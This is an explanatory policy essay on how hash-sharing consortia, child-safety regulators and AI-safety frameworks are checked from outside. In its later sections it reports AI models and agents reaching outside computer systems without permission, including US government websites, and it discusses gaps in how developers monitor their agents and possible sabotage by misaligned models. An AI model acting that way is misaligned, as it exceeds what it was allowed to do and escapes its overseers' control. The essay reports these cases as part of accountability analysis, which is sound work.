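Nearly all of that feedback agreed with the listing. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because members choose which hashes to comment on and the other 98% have no recorded feedback. Checking a random sample of 1,000 hashes would provide better evidence. If reviewers found 30 mistakes, the error rate would be about 3%, plus or minus one percentage point, or roughly 72,000 wrongly listed hashes. If they found none, GIFCT could show its critics good evidence that errors are rare.

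GIFCT has made other reforms. In 2021 it commissioned a human-rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). GIFCT's *Transparency Report 2022* (2022) records that its own staff had taken over management of the database from the companies. In 2024 researchers from START, a terrorism research centre, led a review with members and experts from six government and civil society organisations. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to carry out their recommendations on transparency and accuracy in 2025. Members also removed enough unneeded hashes in 2024 to shrink the database slightly.

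The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with consulting outside experts and reporting regularly. It also reports that participants in a discussion insisted that human rights checks like these must be continuous. A single assessment from 2021 is little help in judging hashes that members have added since.

Control of GIFCT has changed less. BSR found that a board of four founding companies was not sustainable, and recommended that GIFCT consider sharing decisions with outsiders within two years. More than four years later, members elected Discord and Twitch to join Meta, Microsoft and YouTube on the board for 2026. GIFCT's review of the year, *2025* (2025), presents their election as carrying out BSR's recommendation to expand the board beyond the founders.

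It does so only in part, because the new board members are also technology companies. The advisory committee, which includes people from governments and civil society, can recommend changes but can't order them. The companies on the board also fund GIFCT's operations, so the organization depends on the firms whose listings it would need to question.

A stronger check would be an outside panel that reviews a random sample of newly listed files while the platforms still have them and can remove any listed by mistake. For child abuse images, the reviewers would have to work inside an organisation with legal permission to hold the files. GIFCT would face fewer legal obstacles, and it needs outside review more because its definition depends so much on judgement.

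## What happens on platforms that do not join or do not scan?

A hash list has no effect on a platform that doesn't check its uploads against it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 2,000 online companies registered to report suspected child abuse, but only 78 that were using NCMEC's list of 12.1 million hashes at the end of the year. Some of the others use another organisation's list, so more than 78 companies scan, but nobody knows how many more. Many of the others have probably never hosted an illegal image. American law requires companies to report abuse material they become aware of, but not to look for it.

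### What a low count means

NCMEC publishes the number of reports it receives from each company. These are some of the totals in its *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024).

| Service or company | Reports in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 17,838,422 |
| Instagram | 11,430,007 |
| Google | 1,470,958 |
| WhatsApp | 1,389,618 |
| Twitter and X (two entries combined) | 870,503 |
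| 4chan | 1,657 |
| Apple | 267 |
| Mastodon gGmbH | 16 |

A service may report very little because it is small, because its users share few illegal images, or because nobody looks for them. Comparing reports per user accounts for size. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, estimates that 49% of the world's population used Meta's services in 2023. On that estimate, Meta made nearly 800 reports for every 100,000 users. Mastodon gGmbH, a German nonprofit that runs a social media server with about 240,000 active users, made about 7 per 100,000. These rates can't show whether Mastodon's users shared fewer illegal images or its staff had fewer ways to detect them.

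Evidence from outside a company is needed to tell whether its low count of reports means there was little to find. The children's charity NSPCC used freedom of information requests to show that police in England and Wales had linked Apple to 337 recorded offences involving child abuse images in the year to March 2023, according to thetimes.gr, citing *The Guardian*. That is more than Apple reported worldwide in 2023, so its low count can't mean there was little to find. In 2020 an Apple executive told a colleague that Apple was the "greatest" platform for distributing such material, according to the campaign group Heat Initiative (2026).

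Encryption doesn't explain Apple's count either. WhatsApp encrypts its messages and still made 1.4 million reports, because it can check unencrypted material such as profile pictures and act on what users report. Apple can decrypt most photos that customers keep on iCloud, unless they turn on a stronger encryption setting.

High counts also need careful reading. Heat Initiative contrasts Apple's fewer than 300 reports in 2025 with more than a million each from Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon. But NCMEC says that more than 1.1 million reports came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. According to NCMEC, these reports contained nothing to help police find an offender or a victim. Amazon deserves credit for checking the data, but the count is weak evidence about abuse on its services.

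Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* links the 2024 part of the fall to "bundling", which combines related reports into one, and to Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption. The total doesn't show how much of the fall came from bundling, which loses nothing important, and how much came from encryption, which may hide real cases. Grimm also compared companies' own figures with NCMEC's and found that about half of the organisations studied published either nothing useful or data with severe problems.

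### Questions that companies must answer

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can legally require companies to disclose what they scan. In July 2024 it began requiring eight companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to report every six months for two years.

The answers cover individual products, unlike NCMEC's totals. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* describes what companies did in the second half of 2025 to detect sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's intimate images.

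| Service | Detection of sexual extortion, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Apple's iMessage | No proactive detection of extortion. A tool that blurs nude images was on by default for users registered as under 18 |
| Discord | No language analysis. Discord had ended a trial because the results weren't accurate enough. It used a separate tool to find groups engaged in extortion |
| Google Chat, Meet and Messages | No proactive detection |
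| Microsoft Teams | No proactive detection, only reports from users |
| Snapchat | Language analysis only of material that users had reported |
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Language analysis by default, but much less of it in private messages |

Encryption is an obstacle to scanning on iMessage, but Teams is not end-to-end encrypted by default, so Microsoft can't give the same reason there. Google also said it received no user reports of child sexual exploitation on Google Messages anywhere in the world during those six months. That figure is misleading because, as eSafety noted, users had to complete a long and complicated web form to make a report.

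Answering is compulsory, but the first penalties were small. In October 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for leaving questions unanswered and gave Google a formal warning for vague replies. X argued that the notice had gone to Twitter, which no longer existed after merging into X. The Federal Court rejected that argument in 2024, and X lost its appeal in 2025. In February 2025 eSafety fined the messaging service Telegram A$957,780 for answering about five months late. A large company could easily decide to pay such a fine rather than give an embarrassing answer.

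Some companies have nevertheless changed what they do. eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* reports that Discord, Microsoft and WhatsApp were matching more material against hash lists than in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft later extended the checks to images attached to Outlook emails and to files on OneDrive, its storage service, according to a briefing by eSafety (2026). The companies might have made these changes anyway. Apple's case is better evidence of eSafety's influence. In 2022 eSafety criticised Apple for giving users no way to report abuse inside its apps. Nearly two years later, Apple added a way to report unwanted nude images, starting with children in Australia, which the eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called "no coincidence".

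The main weakness is that the companies report on themselves. A company risks more by giving eSafety a false answer than by giving an industry body a false self-attestation, but eSafety would still need a test or an informant to discover that the company's scanner had stopped working.

### What Stanford found

In 2023, outsiders noticed that Twitter's scanner had stopped working properly. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of online platforms, were collecting tweets for another project. Their software compared the images with PhotoDNA hashes of known abuse material, so nobody had to look at them. Between March and May, it found more than 40 matches in about 100,000 tweets. Twitter should have blocked these images because they were already on lists of known material.

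The researchers reported the images to NCMEC, but they no longer knew anyone on Twitter's safety staff, so they had to reach the company through an intermediary. The problem appeared to be fixed by 20 May. Twitter and X made 870,503 reports that year, so nobody could have spotted the lapse from the annual count.

Two of the researchers then studied the Fediverse, a network of independently run servers that has no central scanner and whose users can follow one another. Many of the servers use software called Mastodon. For *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, Thiel and DiResta (2023) checked about 325,000 public posts from 25 of the largest accessible servers over two days. They found 112 matches with known abuse material, or about one in every 2,900 posts, and nearly 2,000 posts using hashtags associated with it, as Silicon Republic's *Mastodon is full of child abuse material, study claims*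 (2023) reports.

The rate shouldn't be applied to the whole network, because two days is a short period and one busy account could have produced many of the matches. The matches are hard to dispute, though. The explanation is also plausible, because the usual tools were built for companies that control their whole service. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford researchers sound alarm on Mastodon’s significant child sexual abuse material problem* (2023) notes that the software had no built-in way to report abuse images to a child safety organisation. A volunteer who runs a server may also be storing copies of posts that arrived from other servers.

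People on the network disagreed about the report. We Distribute's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*, written by someone who had been on the network since it began, called the report controversial but used it to start a discussion about safety. No company could require a scanner on every server, so any improvement depended on persuading the people who ran the servers.

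Either study would be harder to repeat now. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. The observatory had also faced lawsuits and congressional demands over its separate work on election rumours. Its founding director left in late 2023, and by June 2024 Stanford had let several staff contracts lapse, including DiResta's. The university said the work on child safety would continue.

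European law has restored some access. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. But the right doesn't cover small platforms, which are the least likely to have anyone else checking them.

### Why services stay out

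NCMEC doesn't charge for its reporting system, but a platform still has to install the matching software, review what it flags and deal with the police. Google can easily pay for this work, but it is a serious burden for a volunteer running a service with a few thousand users. Small services may also fail to meet a consortium's entry rules. GIFCT, for example, requires regular transparency reports, which a two-person company may never have written.

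Other services object on principle. Telegram presented itself as a defender of private speech and for years refused to work with NCMEC or the IWF. In August 2024 French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in an investigation into crimes on the service, including the distribution of child abuse images. Durov denied wrongdoing. Telegram joined the IWF that December. The company didn't say that it joined because of the arrest, but years of requests from child safety groups had not persuaded it to.

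End-to-end encryption keeps many services from scanning messages even when they scan everything else. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read an encrypted message, so the company can't compute a hash from a picture as it passes through. The company could check the picture only on a user's device, before encryption or after decryption, or by removing the encryption. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would remove the encryption from Instagram's private messages that May, and eSafety urged it to start scanning them.

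### The case against scanning

In August 2021 Apple proposed a system meant to answer the privacy objection. An iPhone would compute a hash of each photo on its way to iCloud and compare it with a list of known abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about photos that didn't match, and its staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches. Privacy groups objected strongly. Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

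Critics mainly objected that the software would work the same way whatever the list contained. A phone that can search for abuse images can also search for banned political cartoons if someone adds their hashes, and its owner can't tell from the hashes what the phone is searching for. Apple promised to refuse any demand to add such images, but it must obey the law in every country where it sells phones. The worry has some basis, since GIFCT's list has already grown well beyond its original scope.

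Mistakes can also do lasting damage. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google refused to restore his account even after the police cleared him. The software was designed to detect new abuse images, so matching against a hash list of known ones wouldn't have flagged his pictures. But someone who loses an email account through a mistaken flag may also lose years of photographs and access to other services.

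The people in the images also have a claim to privacy. NCMEC has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

The privacy argument against scanning is strongest for people's own devices and encrypted messages, where scanning would create access that doesn't exist now. It is much weaker for files a company can already read, especially ones shared through a public link. Apple could have scanned ordinary iCloud photos on its own servers, as its competitors do, without adding anything to people's phones.

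Victims have had little success suing Apple over that decision. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over images on iCloud, but said the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act, according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. West Virginia has also sued Apple, and *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reports that the case will stay in state court.

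### Help for services that want to join

When a platform lacks staff or knowledge, help makes more sense than pressure. Tech Against Terrorism mentors companies that don't yet meet GIFCT's conditions, for instance by helping them write rules on terrorist content and produce a first transparency report. Companies also use different systems to hash videos, so a hash from one may be useless to another. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, is trying to fix this. Its *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* describes a project with NCMEC, Meta, Google and the nonprofit Thorn that lets companies with different systems check videos against NCMEC's database.

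The Tech Coalition also runs Lantern, which it launched in 2023 to share information about accounts as well as files. If a gaming site bans a man for grooming a child, it can pass on his username or email address so that other members can check whether he has an account with them. In an early trial, links from the file-sharing company Mega helped Meta remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

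Lantern can't warn a service that hasn't joined. Members are supposed to investigate a warning from another company rather than treat it as proof, but someone a member wrongly reports may not know why several of their accounts came under suspicion. The Tech Coalition's governing board is made up of people from member companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Roblox, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*.

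### Britain makes scanning a duty

Since March 2025, Ofcom's rules under the Online Safety Act have required certain services to match images against lists of known child abuse material. This requirement applies to file-sharing and storage services of any size that are at high risk of hosting it. It also applies to other high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users and medium-risk services with more than 7 million. It doesn't cover private messages. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

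Including small file-sharing services was sensible, since people had used such sites to spread footage of the Buffalo attack. By October 2025, two of these services had introduced hash-matching after Ofcom contacted them. Several others had instead blocked visitors from the UK, which ended their exposure to British law but left any illegal files available in other countries.

That month Ofcom also fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information, plus £100 for each day it delayed. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom has much less power over a foreign company with no staff or assets in the UK, although it can ask a British court to make internet providers block the site.

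### Europe makes scanning legal, for now

EU privacy law restricts the scanning of private messages, but a temporary exemption from 2021 allowed companies to do it voluntarily. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. The Parliament's July press release, *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), announced that members had voted for a narrower version that excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. National governments accepted it on 23 July, and it lasts until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

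Two lapses in the exemption's legal cover provide rare but mixed evidence about what happens when scanning loses its legal basis. During the first, from December 2020 until the exemption took effect in 2021, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. During the second, German federal police still received more than 10,000 tips a month, and *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) concludes that the lapse changed nothing.

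Both could be right. Some companies may have kept scanning in 2026 despite the legal risk, and the exemption covered only private communications, so reports about public posts could continue. The German figure also covers only one country and less than three months. Neither number of reports measures how much abuse took place.

The EU is still negotiating a permanent law. In June 2026, the dispute was over whether services may choose to scan all users or must scan only those under suspicion (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, calls voluntary scanning of everyone "error-prone mass surveillance" (Euronews, 2025). Scanning only suspects would intrude on far fewer people, but it would miss anyone the police had no reason to suspect, and hash lists are valuable largely because they help find those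 people.

### Less harm, or harm somewhere else?

Pressure has clearly made some companies scan more. It is much less certain that children are safer as a result, because the available measures count only what people find. Reports to NCMEC fell by 41% between 2023 and 2025. The IWF, which doesn't depend on companies' reports, confirmed 7% more cases of abuse material in 2025 than in 2024, according to its *Types of Reports*. That increase could mean that there was more abuse material online or that analysts had become better at finding it.

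There is good evidence that offenders use several services, but not that scanning drove them from one to another. In the sexual extortion complaints eSafety received in late 2025, offenders most often made first contact on Tinder and made threats on WhatsApp and Telegram. They may have moved the conversation to avoid detection, or because people who meet on a dating app usually continue talking somewhere else.

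A better test would track the same known files across many services before and after a rule took effect. If copies disappeared from the services covered by Ofcom's rules and didn't increase elsewhere, the rules would have reduced the supply. An organisation with legal permission to handle the material, such as the IWF, could run the test, but it would need to inspect services that have so far declined to give anyone access.

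## What do frontier AI developers promise, and who checks?

A platform and its inspector can agree on what counts as a miss because the illegal files are already on a list. AI developers have no shared list of dangerous abilities. Each publishes its own frontier AI safety framework, and the same company usually sets the danger levels, runs the tests and decides whether its model is safe enough to release.

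Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

### What is in a framework?

A framework sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It also names the people who decide whether it is safe to go ahead. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds.

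| Threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
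| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress |

Anthropic defines the last threshold in the most detail. Suppose better methods and more computing power normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, making training 81 times more effective. But Anthropic must also judge whether AI plausibly caused the speed-up, which is much harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that the decision was more subjective than it would like.

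Anthropic uses software to block dangerous requests about known types of weapon and vets users who need an exemption, much as a DNA supplier checks both the order and the customer. It also pays people who find weaknesses in these defences and protects the model from theft.

Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. The decision needs the approval of the board and the trust only if Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

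The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. OpenAI may not release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what to do, but senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

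At both companies, the people who normally make the final decision include executives who are also responsible for revenue. Those executives may be sincere, but they have the same conflict of interest a bank had when it decided whether its own scam warnings had been effective.

### The common part

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But the companies set the levels themselves, so the levels can differ from one company to another.

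The industry also has a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes advice on how to write frameworks and test models, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. The arrangement is closer to the platforms' exchange of hashes than to the card networks' security rules, because the forum's advice does not bind members the way a card contract binds a shop.

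So frontier AI does not yet have a full consortium standard. Without one, a company's record of keeping its promises is weak evidence of how careful it is, because vague promises are easier to keep than precise and demanding ones.

A real common standard may be coming. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation, supervised by a government regulator, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. An AI body with the same powers would be much stronger than anything the companies have now.

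### What the latest revisions changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, it committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow those recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

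Anthropic still promises that if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The rewrite also made some things stricter. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A later revision, in April, let the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

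In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy accepts that the company had given people the impression it would pause on its own if necessary, but argues that the changes will reduce risk. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better to admit the constraints than to keep a promise in the policy that the company won't honour.

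GovAI is right that a promise the company won't keep has little value, but the old promise gave outsiders something definite to check. The industry recommendations ask developers for "a strong argument" that their models are safe, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether an argument is strong.

OpenAI's framework also depends partly on its competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, a careless company can lower the standard at a careful one, which non-members in the chemical industry couldn't do, although they could undercut members' prices.

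On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against employees with sophisticated skills. It described the change as minor. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what any company can defend against, but the timing makes it look as if Anthropic adjusted the requirement to fit what it could achieve.

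Not every revision has loosened a framework. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate large numbers of people.

### Who checks from outside?

Most of the outside checks cover only whether a company kept its promises, not whether those promises were good enough.

| Check | Is the promise good enough? | Did the company keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Requires certain topics but sets no level of safety | Yes, and the state can sue |
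| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Yes, and the state can sue |
| EU code of practice | Partly, because it specifies some tests and safeguards | Yes, and the European Commission can enforce the law behind it |
| Government testing institutes | Test the models and safeguards directly | Not their main job |
| White House accord | Lets each company design its own controls | An auditor checks whether the controls work |
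| Anthropic's yearly outside review | No | Yes, but only whether it followed its procedures |

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not punish staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, which is similar to the card networks' routine fines. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the penalty.

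The law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but companies can choose which promises to put in the document the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also deals with legal duties in separate documents.

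Companies have good reasons to do this, since the laws have their own definitions of catastrophic risk. But it could leave a company's most ambitious promises in the document that is hardest to enforce, and a court might have to decide how much the law covers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

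**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which in many cases calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. The code is more detailed than the American laws about what a framework should contain, but companies still have a lot of freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

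Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that the code demands extensive measures against misuse. But they warn that industry's role in writing standards and the discretion left to companies could weaken the rules. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, which could delay action, and governments struggle to pay for enough technical experts. The paper is about AI systems that act on their own, which are behind most of the recent incidents.

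**Government institutes.** The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run their own tests on models, usually under agreements with the developers. The US centre is part of NIST, which also tests DNA screening software. These tests come closest to showing whether a safeguard works, because the testers try to get past it instead of reading a description of it. But the institutes' access depends largely on the developers' cooperation.

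### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that the accord is under 400 words. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it. If so, the industry wrote much of its own rules here, as it did with screening standards.

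*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company needs internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls must cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other computer systems in unintended ways.

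The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to these dates with the president's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
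| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditor may be in place a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and has no deadline for finishing. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also refers to the company's own "minimum internal standards", so six auditors could each check against different standards.

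Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a comparison with a constitution. The accord says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that, for now, it leaves companies free to decide how much oversight they get. Görgen (2026) adds in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company for a bad one.

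These are strong objections, because the successful American nuclear scheme had a regulator to turn to when a plant ignored its inspectors. Still, the accord's audits have a better aim than many industry audits. An AI auditor is supposed to find out whether the controls work, while Responsible Care's early outside reviews checked whether a chemical company had a plan. A good auditor with a broad contract could learn a lot this way, but one with a narrow contract could spend the time reading policy documents.

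### Gaps that companies found themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. This is the best evidence so far that a developer's internal tests can stop a valuable product, but it doesn't show how often a model passes when it should have failed.

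Developers have also disclosed failures during testing. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and began preparing a new version of its framework. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

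Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy found smaller compliance gaps. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic said the gaps created minimal risk at most, and it was probably right.

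Anthropic responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by relaxing the policy, requiring tests every six months instead of every three. It argued that rushing tests makes them worse. That is reasonable, but a developer that writes its own framework can move a deadline it has missed, which a shop bound by the card networks' rules can't do.

Developers also assess their own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026 the company met a goal, set in February, to build an internal method for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic compared its automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September. This goal is better than a vague promise to improve because somebody else could repeat the comparison, but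 Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

### Gaps that other people found

**Invited evaluators.** In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and questioned the method behind them, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

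**Government institutes.** OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the American centre had found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its customer. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards. The public learned of the problems from OpenAI after the fix, much as happened with the flaw in DNA screening software.

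**Outside scorecards.** *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a low score could mean that a company's security is weak or that it doesn't discuss its security publicly. Low counts of child abuse reports are ambiguous in the same way.

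Other outsiders check whether a particular release kept a developer's promise. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing its safety tests at the same time. Google had published the information weeks after the release, and it replied that it was keeping its commitments.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a more serious allegation, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

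OpenAI may well have intended the rule to mean what it said it meant. But when a company both writes and interprets an ambiguous rule, outsiders can hardly ever prove a violation.

**Whistleblowers and journalists.** In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported, citing people at OpenAI, that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. The published test results didn't show how rushed the testers had been, so only insiders could have revealed this.

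Two months earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that former OpenAI employees could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the terms. Agreements like these can hide a compliance gap for years. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also lets staff report violations anonymously and gives at least 200 employees the full text of each risk report.

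Some gaps go unnoticed by everyone for a while. Görgen, citing CNN, writes that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission some months earlier. The company had not noticed at the time. In a case like that, the company's incident log would not have helped an auditor, because nobody had made an entry.

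### Models that never leave the building

Gaps are hardest for outsiders to see when they involve models that a company uses only internally. Customers can't test these models, researchers can't compare them, and a developer may run one for months before announcing it. They are often the company's most capable models, and the company may use them to help write and test their successors.

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to include an internal model if the company decides that the model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. This includes any model that does large-scale research entirely on its own. If Anthropic makes such a decision between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A model's ability to help make weapons doesn't trigger these requirements by itself, presumably because few people can misuse a model that has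 no outside users.

This is more than most industries disclose about products they haven't sold. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that the model is dangerous enough to count, so a slow or mistaken decision delays everything that follows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, analyses a model called Mythos 5 and another identified only as "Model 2". One limitation the report lists is that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

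California's law helps a little by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of how they have assessed the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The state can exempt these summaries from public-records requests, so officials may learn something that researchers and journalists can't, although the officials still depend on the company's description.

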